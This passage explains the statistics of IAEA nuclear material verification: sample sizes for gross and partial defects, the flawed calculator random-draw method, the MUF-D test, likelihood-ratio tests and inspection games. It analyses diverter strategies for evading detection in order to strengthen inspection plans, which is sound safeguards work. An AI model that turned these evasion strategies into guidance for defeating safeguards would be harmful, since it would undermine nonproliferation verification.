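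The mixed-oxide example contains a fraction too, since 8 kg divided by 0.375 kg is 21.3. Twenty-one containers hold only 7.875 kg, so the diverter needs 22 to reach the goal. The fraction does no harm here because using 21.3 instead of 22 slightly understates the number of defects, which makes the sample larger.

### When the containers hold different amounts

A more serious weakness is that the formula uses the average amount of material per container. Containers hold different amounts, and a diverter who can read the inventory list will empty the fullest ones.

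Suppose the 12,000 containers still average 20 kg, but half hold 10 kg and half hold 30 kg. The diverter needs only 50 of the 30 kg containers to collect 1,500 kg. A sample of 470 then detects the diversion about 86% of the time instead of 95%. To get back to 95% while still sampling from the whole stock, inspectors would need to check a total of 698 containers.

A solution that needs fewer checks is to treat the two sizes as separate strata. The formula then gives a sample of 349 of the 6,000 large containers and 119 of the 6,000 small ones. The total of 468 is two fewer than in the original plan, but it restores the 95% detection probability because more of the checks are on the containers that a diverter would prefer. This is a practical reason to group similar items carefully before sampling.

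Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, started with this kind of stratum, in which the weights cluster around a few values. They then considered more general patterns and worked out how to change the sample size for a particular diversion strategy. Their plots relate the sample size to the items' mean weight and the scatter around it.

Even in a well-defined stratum, the contents vary because no process fills every container equally. If they followed a normal distribution with a mean of 20 kg and a standard deviation of 1 kg, the fullest containers would hold nearly 23 kg each. A diverter who chose those would need to empty 66 containers instead of 75, and the chance of detection with 470 samples would fall from 95% to about 93%. The reduction is small here, but it grows with the spread and is greatest where a few items are much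 larger than the rest.

Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, model the problem similarly. Each item's mass is random, and the operator collects a significant quantity by emptying as few items as possible. The number of falsified items and the sample size needed to find one are therefore also random. They judge a plan by its expected sample size, which measures inspection effort, and its expected probability of selecting a falsified item, which measures effectiveness.

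### Drawing the sample

The probabilities hold only if every container has the same chance of selection. If an inspector checks only the containers near the door, those at the back have no chance of being selected, and the operator decides which containers go there. The manual also advises inspectors not to trust their own idea of a random choice, since people find it hard to avoid patterns.

Inspectors number every item on a complete list from 1 to N. The list must be final before the draw, so that the operator cannot correct the selected entries.

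In the manual's example, the inspector uses a printed table of random digits to choose 48 of the 360 mixed-oxide containers. The inspector picks a starting point, reads three digits at a time, and ignores numbers that are above 360 or have already come up. Three numbers repeat in the example, so it takes 51 to get 48 different containers. Finding individual numbers is slow when containers are stacked, so inspectors can use a computer list of how many containers to skip before each check: skip two, check one, skip 12, check one, and so on.

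The manual's procedure for drawing a sample with a pocket calculator has a flaw. The inspector chooses a three-digit number such as 298, multiplies it by 997 and keeps the last three digits, which are 106. Half of that is 53, the first container to check. Multiplying 106 by 997 and repeating the steps gives 341, then 477, then 69. These numbers are all odd, though they look random. Multiplying by 997 and keeping the last three digits never changes the remainder when the number is divided by four. After halving and rounding down, a single starting number therefore leads either only to odd-numbered containers or only to even-numbered ones.

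Somebody who knew this could empty 22 even-numbered containers. The inspectors would miss them whenever the starting number led to odd-numbered containers, which would happen about half the time instead of the planned 5%. The formula would still give a sample size of 48, and nothing in the sample would show that half the containers had no chance of selection. A better random number generator removes the flaw.

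Even a good random number generator gives no protection if the operator can predict its output, so the manual requires a different starting number for each use of the calculator method. It also instructs inspectors not to reuse a computer-generated list at the same plant, since an operator who kept the old list would know which containers were safe to empty.

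## Measuring sampled items to find partial falsification

The sample of 470 containers is meant to catch a diverter who empties whole containers. A diverter who expects inspectors to tip the containers can leave enough powder in each one to pass. Taking 8 kg from each of 188 containers also yields 1,500 kg, and leaves each one 60% full, which may feel about right when an inspector tips it. To find these shortages, inspectors have to measure some of the containers with better instruments.

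### The gap below a quick test

The IAEA manual describes the weakness of a quick test by γ (gamma), the largest fraction of an item's material that can be missing without the test revealing it. For planning, inspectors assume that the test always finds a shortage larger than γ and never finds a smaller one. For tipping, the manual suggests a γ of 0.5, because an inspector would notice if a container held less than half its recorded amount.

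If the test gives a reading, γ depends on the measurement error. The manual sets γ at four times δ, the relative standard deviation of the difference between the operator's and the inspector's figures. With a δ of 5%, γ is 0.20, so planners assume the instrument misses shortages of up to 4 kg in a 20 kg container.

The manual's radiation meter is more precise, with an error of 2.5%, which gives a γ of 0.10, but it measures only enrichment. For powder at 3.25% enrichment, a reading that is off by more than 0.325 percentage points counts as a defect, so the meter would reveal if someone had replaced the powder with natural uranium. A half-full container of the original powder could still show the right enrichment, so the inspector also has to weigh or tip the container.

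### Fewer items, better instruments

A diverter who knows the coarse test will take as much from each container as the test allows, which is γx. Reaching the goal amount then means falsifying M/(γx) containers instead of M/x. Putting γx in place of x in the attribute formula gives the sample for the better instrument:

n = N(1 − β^(γx/M))

For the powder, a γ of 0.20 means taking 4 kg from each of 375 containers. The formula gives 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(4/1,500)) = 95.48, so inspectors measure 96.

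The sample is about a fifth of the original 470 because the diverter has to falsify five times as many containers. But the coarse instrument may not detect that a container holds 16 kg instead of 20 kg, so the inspectors need one with a much smaller error. For weighing this powder and analysing samples of it in a laboratory, the manual calculates a defect threshold of 0.118 kg per container. A 4 kg shortage is more than 30 times that.

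Inspectors could combine three tests for the powder, using the manual's values for γ:

| Test | Shortages it finds | Largest shortage the coarser test misses | Containers falsified | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tipping | Over 50% | None (whole container, 20 kg) | 75 | 470 |
| Instrument with 5% error | Over 20% | 10 kg | 150 | 238 |
| Weighing and laboratory analysis | Over about 0.6% | 4 kg | 375 | 96 |

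A laboratory analysis will also reveal an empty container, so the 96 containers analysed there can count towards the other two samples. The inspectors then need to measure only another 142 with the instrument and tip another 232, for a total of 470 containers.

A better coarse instrument saves laboratory work. If its error were 2.5% instead of 5%, γ would fall to 0.10 and the laboratory sample to 48. But if the inspectors planned for a γ of 0.10 and the true value was 0.20, those 48 analyses would have only a 78% chance of including a container that was 4 kg short. The manual therefore advises choosing the higher value of γ when in doubt.

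In the manual's mixed-oxide example, γ is 0.04 and each container holds 0.375 kg of plutonium, so a diverter can take only 15 g from each without failing the coarse test. The formula gives a sample size of 2.02, which rounds up to three. The manual also recommends three as a working minimum for any stratum, because a single comparison provides little information. Taking 15 g from all 360 containers would yield only 5.4 kg, so a diverter could not reach the goal amount of 8 kg this way from this stratum alone.

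A diverter might empty some containers and take a little from others. Suppose 900 kg of the uranium comes from 45 emptied containers and 600 kg from 150 containers that each lose 4 kg. The chance that the coarse sample misses all the emptied containers is 0.166, and the chance that the laboratory sample misses all the partly emptied ones is 0.300. The chance that both happen is the product, just under 0.05, as planned. The manual shows that this holds for any split between large and medium falsifications if every test in every stratum uses the same β.

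If one test is weaker, the diverter can concentrate on the falsifications that only this test would find. In the manual's example, the diverter uses false entries to hide the removal of 60% of the goal amount. If β is 0.05 for every test, the detection probability is 83%. If inspectors let β rise to 0.50 for the coarse test in one large stratum, the diverter can take the whole 60% from that stratum, and the detection probability drops to 34%.

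### Three instruments at a spent fuel pond

The same method applies to spent reactor fuel. Operators keep it under water before moving it into dry storage casks, where inspectors can hardly check it again. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, worked out plans for three instruments. Each has a different limit on what it can detect:

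- The Improved Cerenkov Viewing Device shows the glow that irradiated fuel produces in water. An experienced inspector needs about three seconds per assembly, but the device reveals a falsification only if all the fuel pins are gone.
- The Digital Cerenkov Viewing Device records and analyses an image of the glow. It takes about a minute and can detect the removal of 30% or more of the pins.
- The Passive Gamma Emission Tomography system measures gamma radiation from around the assembly and can detect a single missing pin. It takes about seven minutes, including the time to move the assembly into position.

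One example is a pond with 2,500 assemblies from a boiling water reactor. Each has 96 pins and contains 2 kg of plutonium. To collect 8 kg, a diverter could remove all the pins from four assemblies, 95 pins from each of five, or 28 pins from each of 14. The second option stays just below what the simple device can detect, and the third stays just below what the digital device can detect.

For a detection probability of 90%, inspectors need 379 measurements with tomography, 543 with the digital device and 172 with the simple one. An experienced inspector would spend about 53 hours measuring, 44 of them on tomography. Krieger and colleagues call this unrealistic. If inspectors accept a 50% detection probability, they need 121, 203 and 74 measurements respectively, which would take about 17 hours.

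Most of the measurement time goes to covering removals that the tomograph can detect but the digital device cannot. By the same formula, if the digital device could detect the removal of a tenth of the pins, the tomography sample would fall from 379 to 131 and the total time to under 30 hours. A 100-assembly plan with 25 tomography measurements, 65 with the digital device and ten with the simple one would detect the diverter who takes 28 pins only about 13% of the time.

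Two assumptions behind these plans favour the inspector. One is that no dummy pins give a signal similar to spent fuel, and the other is that the diverter removes the same number of pins from every falsified assembly. Krieger and colleagues also examine diverters who vary the number and find that the detection probability then depends on the order in which inspectors take the samples.

### When a difference counts as an alarm

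A real instrument has no sharp detection limit, so the same shortage may trigger an alarm in one measurement and go undetected in the next. Treating each test as all or nothing is a simplification that makes planning easier.

Burr (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards calculations*, sets out the test for a single item. If o is the operator's value and i the inspector's, the relative difference is:

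d = (o − i)/o

The item raises an alarm if d exceeds about 3δ, where δ is the square root of the sum of the squared random and systematic errors of both parties. The difference is divided by the operator's measurement because the true amount, which would be the ideal divisor, is unknown, and the operator's measurement is usually more accurate than the inspector's.

The alarm threshold, set as a multiple of δ, determines how often correctly declared items cause false alarms. With normally distributed errors, a difference beyond 3δ in either direction occurs by chance about once in 370 measurements. If the errors on different items are independent, a sample of 96 correctly declared containers has a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The IAEA manual uses 4δ for both the coarse and the better instrument, which reduces that chance to about 0.6% but lets larger shortages go undetected.

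A container is listed at 20 kg but holds 17.5 kg. The operator's error is negligible, and the inspector's instrument has an error of 5%, or about 1 kg. With a threshold of 3δ, the item fails if d is above 0.15, which means a reading below 17 kg. If the instrument reads 17.3 kg, d is 0.135 and the container passes, even though the inspector chose the right container and an eighth of its uranium is missing. The average reading would be 17.5 kg, half a standard deviation above the alarm point, so the chance of an alarm is 31%.

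### From one item to the whole sample

The inspectors miss a diversion if none of the falsified items they select triggers an alarm. They may select none, one or several, so Burr adds up the possibilities:

P(no detection) = sum over i of Aᵢ × Bᵢ

In this formula, i is the number of falsified items in the sample. Aᵢ is the probability of selecting exactly i falsified items, given by the hypergeometric model used for attribute sampling. Bᵢ is the probability that none of these items triggers an alarm.

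Suppose a small store has ten containers listed at 20 kg, two of which hold only 17.5 kg. An inspector measures three at random with the 5% instrument:

| Falsified containers selected (i) | Chance of selecting that many (Aᵢ) | Chance that none triggers an alarm (Bᵢ) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.467 | 1 | 0.467 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.691 | 0.323 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.478 | 0.032 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.821 |

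The inspector has a 53% chance of selecting at least one falsified container but only an 18% chance of detecting the falsification. Even measuring all ten containers would raise the detection probability only to 52%. With a 1% instrument error, any falsified container in the sample would almost certainly trigger an alarm, so three measurements would give a 53% chance of detection.

One of Burr's examples shows a similar gap. If the operator has falsified ten of 200 items and the inspectors measure 30, they have about an 81% chance of selecting at least one falsified item but only a 27% chance of detecting the falsification. Both sides' measurements have random errors of 10% and systematic errors of 5%, so the two measurements of an item have to differ by about 47% to raise an alarm. With 20, 30 and 40 falsified items, the detection probability falls to 17%, 8% and 6%, as one would expect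 if the same total is spread over more items.

### Shared errors and smaller samples

The 0.478 in the table is 0.691 squared, which is correct only if the errors on the two containers are independent. If the instrument reads too high for every container, both are likely to pass. If the error is completely shared, the chance that neither triggers an alarm is 0.691, the same as for one container. Burr's formula allows for a mixture of random and systematic errors, whereas earlier calculations for item-by-item tests assumed that all errors were random.

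For two containers the difference is small, but it becomes large when inspectors measure hundreds. Suppose they measure all 470 containers of powder in the coarse sample with the 5% instrument and use the manual's threshold of 4δ. The diverter takes 1,500 kg in total, and only alarms on falsified containers count:

| Share taken from each falsified container | Containers falsified | Detection if errors are independent | Detection if the error is fully shared |
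|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 75 | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 150 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 30% | 250 | Over 99% | 98% |
| 20% | 375 | Over 99% | 50% |
| 15% | 500 | 96% | 16% |
| 10% | 750 | 49% | 2% |

When the sample includes many falsified containers, only one of them has to give a low enough reading. If the measurement errors are independent, each falsified container gives another chance of such a reading, so the coarse instrument can find shortages well below its nominal limit of 20%. If the error is fully shared, the extra containers give no extra chances. The 96 laboratory analyses protect against this case because they have a 95% chance of including a container with a 20% shortage, whatever the coarse instrument shows.

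When the errors are independent, the laboratory sample can be smaller. In the table, the coarse measurements alone detect a 15% shortage more than 95% of the time, so the laboratory only has to detect smaller ones. Using 0.15 for γ reduces its sample from 96 to 72. Sanborn proposed smaller samples in 1981, using better approximations of the detection probability that are still conservative. Jaech, who helped write the manual that contains the γ formula, also returned to it in *Sample Size Determination for the Variables Tester in the Attributes Mode*.

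Later methods handled more instruments and more kinds of error. *A Comparison of Some Algorithms for Sample Size Determination in Inventory Verification* (Franklin, 1988) presented an algorithm for any number of precision levels and any pattern of correlation between the inspector's errors. The algorithm sets the sample for each instrument based partly on what the less precise instruments are likely to detect. Franklin compared its cost with traditional safeguards algorithms under different assumptions about error and found potential savings.

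Lu and colleagues combine the levels in one calculation. They start with the total number of items to check and calculate the chance of missing the diversion for every possible value of γ, instead of assuming a sharp limit. The second instrument's sample size is the largest number of measurements that any value of γ requires, and the first instrument measures the remaining items. Shortages smaller than about one standard deviation of the first instrument can still go undetected, so inspectors may need a third, more sensitive instrument. Lu and colleagues calculate its sample size in the same way. Their basic method assumes systematic errors, and they treat random errors as a less conservative case.

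Even laboratory analysis can miss small falsifications when inspectors judge each item separately. Someone who took just under 0.118 kg from each of the 12,000 containers would collect about 1,400 kg, nearly the whole goal amount, without the shortfall in any container exceeding the threshold. According to *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests*, the IAEA's plans assume item-by-item tests, although a statistic that combines the differences between declared and measured amounts across a stratum is better at detecting such small falsifications.

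## The operator–inspector difference and the MUF-D test

If someone takes a little material from every container, each shortage may be too small for item tests to detect. But the shortages are all in the same direction, so they accumulate when inspectors add up the differences between the operator's values and their own, while the random errors largely cancel.

### Correcting the operator's balance

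Inspectors start with one stratum. For each sampled item they subtract their own value from the operator's. They then average these differences and multiply by the number of items in the stratum:

D for the stratum = N × average of (operator's value − inspector's value)

Suppose a plant lists 200 cans of plutonium oxide, each with 2 kg of plutonium. Inspectors measure 20 cans and find an average of 0.035 kg less plutonium per can than declared. D for the stratum is 200 × 0.035 = 7 kg, which is the inspectors' estimate of how much the list overstates the stock.

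To get D for the whole plant, inspectors add up the strata, giving each the sign it has in the material balance:

D = D(beginning inventory) + D(receipts) − D(shipments) − D(ending inventory)

If the 200 cans are the ending inventory and the other strata show no difference, D is −7 kg. Suppose the operator reports a MUF of 1 kg. Then:

MUF − D = 1 − (−7) = 8 kg

MUF − D is the balance the inspectors would have found with their own figures. If the ending inventory is 7 kg smaller than the list shows, 7 kg is missing on top of the 1 kg the operator reported. The same reasoning applies to the other terms, so replacing every operator figure with the inspectors' estimate changes MUF by exactly −D.

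The IAEA manual illustrates this with a plant that starts with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800. It should have 700 left, but someone has removed 100. Leaving measurement error aside, and assuming that inspectors measure everything, the results are:

| How the operator records the loss | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists the true ending stock of 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Lists an ending stock of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
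| Overstates shipments by 20 and ending stock by 30 | 50 | −50 | 100 |
| Understates beginning stock by 100 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Understates beginning stock by 100 and ending stock by 40 | 40 | −60 | 100 |

The operator can move the loss between MUF and D but cannot change MUF − D. This holds only for material that inspectors have a chance to measure, and only if their measurements are unbiased. D measures how far the two parties disagree but can't show which of them is right. If the inspector's instrument reads low, an accurate inventory list will seem overstated.

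Some errors also cancel because receipts and shipments have opposite signs in D. In the manual's uranium fuel plant, the inspector weighs 240,000 kg of incoming uranium and 238,800 kg of outgoing pellets on the same scale, which has a persistent error of about 0.044%. On the receipts alone that would be 105 kg, but in D the error applies only to the net 1,200 kg and comes to about half a kilogram.

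### How much D varies by chance

D is never exactly zero, even at an honest plant, so inspectors need its variance. Each difference between the operator's and the inspector's value contains a random error and a systematic error. Let δR and δS be their standard deviations as fractions of the item's content x. Averaging n differences divides the random variance by n but leaves the systematic variance unchanged. Scaling up to the Nx kilograms in the stratum gives:

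variance of D = (Nx)² × (δR²/n + δS²)

The 200 cans hold 400 kg. Suppose the paired differences have a random error of 5% and a systematic error of 0.5%. With 20 cans measured, the random part of D has a standard deviation of 400 × 0.05/√20 = 4.5 kg, and the systematic part has a standard deviation of 400 × 0.005 = 2 kg. Together they give D a standard deviation of √(4.5² + 2²) = 4.9 kg.

Now suppose the operator has taken 40 g from every can, or 8 kg in total, and still lists 2 kg for each. Inspectors raise an alarm only if D is too far below zero, since a positive D would mean that the operator had understated the stock. For a false alarm probability of 5%, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or −8.1 kg. D will average −8 kg, so the chance of an alarm is about 50%. Measuring more cans helps, but by how much depends on the systematic error:

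| Cans measured | Standard deviation of D with 0.5% systematic error | Detection probability | Detection probability with 1% systematic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9 kg | 50% | 38% |
| 50 | 3.5 kg | 75% | 50% |
| 100 | 2.8 kg | 88% | 56% |
| 200 | 2.4 kg | 95% | 60% |
| No random error at all | 2.0 kg | 99% | 64% |

Item tests are much weaker here. Each can is 2% short, which is 0.4 of a standard deviation for a single comparison. With a threshold of three standard deviations, a sample of 20 cans has a 9% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 3% if nothing is missing. If inspectors measured all 200 cans and set the item threshold so that the whole set of tests gave a false alarm 5% of the time, they would detect the falsification about 19% of the time. D would detect it 95% of the time from the same measurements.

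The same 8 kg is easier to find in a smaller stock. If each can held 1 kg, measuring 21 cans would be enough for a 95% detection probability. Burr gives a similar example in which inspectors need to measure 22 of the 200 items in a stratum.

The formula assumes that all the cans hold the same amount. If the contents vary and the errors are proportional to them, the fuller cans contribute larger errors. In another of Burr's examples, with a random error of 10% and a systematic error of 2%, a 50% spread in contents raises the standard deviation of D by about 15%.

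### The limit set by systematic error

The last row of the table shows the best result inspectors could achieve if they eliminated random error. With a systematic error of 1%, D has a standard deviation of at least 4 kg, so no sample size can raise the detection probability above about 64%.

To detect 8 kg with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate, inspectors need a standard deviation of no more than 2.4 kg. The systematic error alone therefore has to be below about 0.6% for a stock of 400 kg, and below about 0.06% for 4,000 kg. The same problem limits MUF at large plants, and sampling cannot solve it.

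The IAEA manual has a more realistic example, a mixed-oxide fuel plant that takes in 1,536 kg of plutonium in a balance period. Errors that more inspector measurements would not reduce give D a standard deviation of 4.9 kg. The goal amount of 8 kg is only 1.6 times that, so even with very large samples inspectors would fail to detect a falsification that large about half the time. The manual also compares two plans for detecting a falsification of 5 kg, one with 427 samples and the other with 287, and both have a detection probability of 17%.

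Inspectors can reduce some systematic errors by varying how they measure. An error specific to one laboratory affects every sample sent there. If inspectors use several laboratories, these errors partly cancel, but errors common to all the laboratories do not. At the manual's uranium plant, the inspectors' laboratory errors contribute a standard deviation of about 181 kg to D if one laboratory analyses all the samples. Distributing the samples among four laboratories, with several strata divided between more than one, lowers this to 123 kg.

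### The variance of MUF − D

It might seem that the variance of MUF − D should be the variance of MUF plus the variance of D. But the operator's measurements go into both figures, so many of the same errors do too. The formula in the IAEA manual is:

V(MUF − D) = V(D) − V(MUF) + 2V₀

V₀ is the part of MUF's variance that comes from systematic errors common to the operator and the inspector. For example, both might sample a drum by the same faulty method.

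The formula depends on how much MUF and D vary together, which statisticians call their covariance. The manual's model contains these errors:

- The operator's own systematic errors appear in full in both MUF and D.
- The operator's random errors appear in MUF for all N items. Only n of them appear in D, but each counts N/n times as much because inspectors scale the sample up to the whole stratum. These two effects cancel, so the covariance includes the whole random part of V(MUF).
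- Systematic errors common to both parties appear in MUF but not in D, because they disappear when inspectors subtract one measurement from the other.
- The inspector's own errors appear only in D.

The covariance of MUF and D is therefore V(MUF) − V₀. The variance of any difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

V(MUF − D) = V(MUF) + V(D) − 2[V(MUF) − V₀]

Simplifying this gives the manual's formula. For its two example plants, the results are:

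| | Uranium fuel plant | Mixed-oxide fuel plant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of MUF | 212 kg uranium | 3.3 kg plutonium |
| Standard deviation of D | 293 kg | 5.2 kg |
| Standard deviation of MUF − D | 202 kg | 4.6 kg |
| Alarm threshold for MUF − D at 5% | 333 kg | 7.5 kg |
| Goal amount | 1,500 kg | 8 kg |

At the uranium plant, MUF − D is slightly more precise than MUF. Subtracting D replaces the operator's systematic errors with the inspector's, which are smaller in this example. Someone who treated MUF and D as independent would calculate a standard deviation of 362 kg and set the alarm threshold far too high.

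The mixed-oxide plant shows why it can be useful to combine the two figures. In the manual's example, MUF is 4.2 kg and D is −3.6 kg. At a 5% false alarm rate, MUF would have to exceed 5.4 kg to raise an alarm, and D would have to fall below −8.6 kg. Neither figure crosses its threshold, but MUF − D is 7.8 kg, which exceeds its threshold of 7.5 kg.

Inspectors can tell little from the alarm about how much is missing. The 90% confidence interval for the true amount runs from 0.3 to 15.4 kg, or from almost nothing to nearly two significant quantities. They can draw a firmer conclusion in one example from the manual's uranium plant, where MUF − D is 32.6 kg of uranium-235, with a 95% confidence interval of 21 to 44 kg. There they can conclude that the plant has an unexplained loss and that the loss is well below the goal amount of 75 kg.

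### Separate tests or one combined test

Inspectors can test D and then, if it is acceptable, test MUF, or they can test MUF − D alone. Avenhaus (1981), in *Nuclear Material Accountancy and Data verification (The MUF-D-Problem)*, compares these approaches under a fixed overall false alarm probability. A fair comparison requires this because two tests give an honest operator two chances of a false alarm. To keep the overall rate at 5%, each of the two tests needs a stricter threshold than a single test would.

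The stricter thresholds give a diverter an opportunity to divide the amount so that neither test has much chance of an alarm. The IAEA manual calculates the effect for 8 kg of plutonium at the mixed-oxide plant, with an overall false alarm rate of 2.5%. Its formulas give these detection probabilities:

| How the diverter hides 8 kg | Separate D and MUF tests | MUF − D test |
|---|---|---|
| All into MUF | 55% | 41% |
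| Half into MUF, half through small falsifications | 23% | 42% |
| All through small falsifications | 31% | 42% |

Separate tests of MUF and D work better than the MUF − D test if the whole loss is in MUF, because D then contains only noise and subtracting it makes the loss harder to detect. But a diverter who knows the inspectors' method will not put the whole loss in MUF. Dividing the amount equally between MUF and D cuts the separate tests' detection probability to 23%, but makes almost no difference to the MUF − D test.

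The manual also compares the methods at the uranium plant, this time including the tests for larger defects in single items. A diverter who chooses the best strategy against MUF − D escapes detection 7.0% of the time. The best strategy tried against separate tests succeeds 9.5% of the time. Again, separate tests work better against some strategies. If the diverter hides 1,050 kg through larger falsifications and puts 450 kg into MUF, the chance of escape is 7.0% with MUF − D and 5.3% with separate tests.

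Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu (1980), in *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances*, prove that MUF − D gives the highest detection probability if the operator falsifies every item in a class by the same amount, but they do not claim that it is best against every strategy. They studied a plant near Hanau in West Germany that made fuel from highly enriched uranium, partly to decide whether inspectors should give up the statistically best test for one with practical advantages.

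Testing MUF and D separately helps to locate the problem. A large negative D suggests that the inventory list is wrong or that the operator's or inspector's instruments are biased. A large MUF with an acceptable D suggests that the records are accurate and the material is missing, or that staff never measured it. MUF − D alone cannot distinguish these cases. The IAEA manual therefore treats tests on D for each stratum as a supplement that helps inspectors find the cause of an alarm. With many such tests, a few will raise alarms by chance.

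### The likelihood-ratio test

In *The Use of (D,MUF) and Maximum-Likelihood Methods for Detecting Falsification and Diversion*, Goldman and Beedgen (1982) examine another way to use both figures. In their model, someone diverts an amount d and falsifies records to hide an amount f. The operator's MUF then averages d − f, while the inspector's version, MUF − D, averages d.

The likelihood-ratio test compares two explanations of the observed balances. In the first, d and f are both zero. In the second, they have whatever non-negative values fit the observations best. If the second explanation fits much better, the inspectors raise an alarm.

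Goldman and Beedgen give two cases in which this test and the separate tests disagree. In both, each party's balance has a standard deviation of 1 kg and the false alarm rate is 5%:

- The operator's MUF is 1 kg and the inspector's is 3 kg. The separate tests raise no alarm, but the likelihood-ratio test does.
- The operator's MUF is 3 kg and the inspector's is −3 kg. The separate tests raise an alarm because the operator reports a large loss. The likelihood-ratio test does not, because the inspector's measurements show a gain of the same size.

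A test on MUF − D would give the same results as the likelihood-ratio test in these two cases, but the two methods can differ considerably in their detection probabilities. Suppose the operator's balance has a standard deviation of 1 kg, the inspector's has one of 2 kg, and somebody has diverted 4 kg. Goldman and Beedgen calculate the middle two columns below, and the last follows from their model:

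| Amount hidden by falsification | Separate tests | Likelihood-ratio test | MUF − D test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 81% | 94% | 64% |
| 2 kg | 50% | 79% | 64% |
| 3 kg | 38% | 60% | 64% |
| 4 kg | 50% | 51% | 64% |

Goldman and Beedgen conclude that the likelihood-ratio test offers far better protection than separate tests when the operator falsifies less than the amount diverted. The unhidden part of the loss still appears in the operator's MUF, and the likelihood-ratio test uses that evidence. But if the operator hides the full 4 kg, the operator's MUF averages zero, so it contains no evidence of the loss. MUF − D then performs best because it relies only on the inspector's balance.

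The likelihood-ratio test can even detect diversion less often than the separate tests when the inspector's measurements are poor. If the inspector's balance has a standard deviation of 4 kg and the operator hides all 4 kg, the separate tests detect the diversion 23% of the time and the likelihood-ratio test 18%. MUF − D would detect it about 26% of the time, so none of the three offers much protection.

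An inspector who expects a careful adversary therefore has good reason to prefer MUF − D, which has the highest minimum in both comparisons. The likelihood-ratio test is better against someone who hides only part of the loss. Separate tests do well when the operator falsifies nothing, and they make an alarm easier to investigate.

### When the falsification is uneven

The calculations for D so far assume that the operator takes the same amount from every can. If the operator takes more from some cans than from others, D also depends on which cans the inspector samples.

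Suppose the diverter empties four of the 200 cans instead of taking 40 g from each. A sample of 20 misses all four about 65% of the time, and D then does not reflect the loss. If the sample includes one empty can, inspectors multiply its 2 kg shortage by ten, which shifts D by −20 kg. D still averages −8 kg over all possible samples, but its standard deviation rises from 4.9 kg to 12.9 kg.

The chance of an alarm falls from 50% to 38%. The usual formula would still give about 50%, even with the larger standard deviation, because it is based on a normal distribution, whereas the possible values of D now fall into separate clusters around 0, −20 and −40 kg. With 100 cans measured, the detection probability is 75% instead of the 88% that the usual calculation gives.

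*Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a conference paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that falsification increases the standard deviations of D and MUF − D, and that under some conditions their distributions are far from normal. Inspectors who ignore this can greatly overestimate their chance of detecting a diversion.

The IAEA manual uses a variance inflation factor to allow for uneven falsification. For planning an inspection, it assumes that falsification makes the random variance of D four times as large. It describes this as a reasonable upper limit, equivalent to changing items by about 3.5 times the random error on a single item. The assumption can greatly increase the workload. In one example for the uranium plant, inspectors need 37 samples with a factor of four but only 15 with a factor of one. For evaluating a plan, the factor grows with the amount diverted, up to the same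 limit. Both rules adjust the variance but keep the normal distribution, so they would not correct the error in the example with four empty cans.

However, uneven falsification is easier to find with item tests. For a sample of 20 from the 200 cans, with the same measurement errors as before, the detection probabilities are:

| How the diverter takes 8 kg | Item tests | D test |
|---|---|---|
| Empties 4 cans | 35% | 38% |
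| Takes half from 8 cans | 58% | 46% |
| Takes 20% from 20 cans | 84% | 48% |
| Takes 10% from 40 cans | 47% | 49% |
| Takes 2% from all 200 cans | 9% | 50% |

The item tests do best against medium-sized shortages. The D test's detection probability depends less on the shortage size the diverter chooses, but it never exceeds about 50% with a sample this small.

Since both tests use the same measurements, inspectors can apply both without measuring more items. In *The effectiveness of sampling plans* (2023), Krieger, Bevill and colleagues at Forschungszentrum Jülich and the IAEA analyse the detection probability of plans that add a D test for the stratum to the usual item tests, and ask whether inspectors could then take smaller samples. In the example of the 200 cans, the D test would add most where the item tests are weakest. It would add little in the case of four empty cans, because neither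 test can detect an empty can that inspectors never select. A plan with smaller samples would still need to include enough items to cover that case.

### Falsification over several balance periods

A diverter can also spread the loss over time. Suppose someone removes 2 kg in each of four balance periods and hides the removals with false entries. If MUF − D has a standard deviation of 4 kg in each period, each removal shifts it by half a standard deviation. Four separate tests with an overall false alarm rate of 5% would detect the diversion about 16% of the time.

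The four results have an expected total of 8 kg. If the errors in different periods are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 8 kg and the detection probability rises to 26%. If the same systematic error accounts for all the uncertainty in every period, the standard deviation is 16 kg and the probability falls to 13%. Recalibrating instruments between periods is therefore as important as choosing the right test.

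A test on the total also has to wait until the last period. The IAEA manual notes that a single test over the whole period has a statistical advantage over several tests on parts of it, but for plutonium the result may come too late. Sequential tests are a compromise. Inspectors update the accumulated result after each balance and raise an alarm as soon as it crosses a threshold.

*International safeguards for a MOX facility* (1989), a report from Los Alamos, develops the theory for sequences of MUF − D and applies it to a modern mixed-oxide fuel plant. It finds that many of the methods for analysing a sequence of MUF values also work for MUF − D. Using MUF − D instead of MUF allows inspectors to look for a gradual loss even if the operator has falsified the records to keep every reported MUF close to zero.

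MUF − D counts a false inventory entry as a loss only once, even if the entry stays on the list. If the ending inventory in one period is overstated by 7 kg, D for that period is −7 kg. The same false stock then becomes part of the beginning inventory of the next period. If it is still listed at the end of that period, it contributes +7 kg to D at the start and −7 kg at the end, which cancel. Apart from measurement error, MUF − D therefore shows the loss in the period when the material was removed, and the next balance shows only what has disappeared since.

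## Sampling as a game between inspector and operator

Each sampling plan described so far has a certain chance of exposing a particular diversion, such as 75 containers emptied of powder. An operator who knows the plan can choose a different diversion, so inspectors need a plan that still works after the operator has reacted to it.

Inspection differs from quality control mainly because an operator may choose to cheat where inspectors are least likely to look. A factory testing its own products looks for accidental defects, which do not become more common where it tests least. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) therefore treats quality control separately from inspection games, in which an adversary acts strategically to break an agreed rule. It also excludes searches, such as a destroyer hunting a submarine, because the submarine breaks no rule by hiding.

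### Two stores and one check

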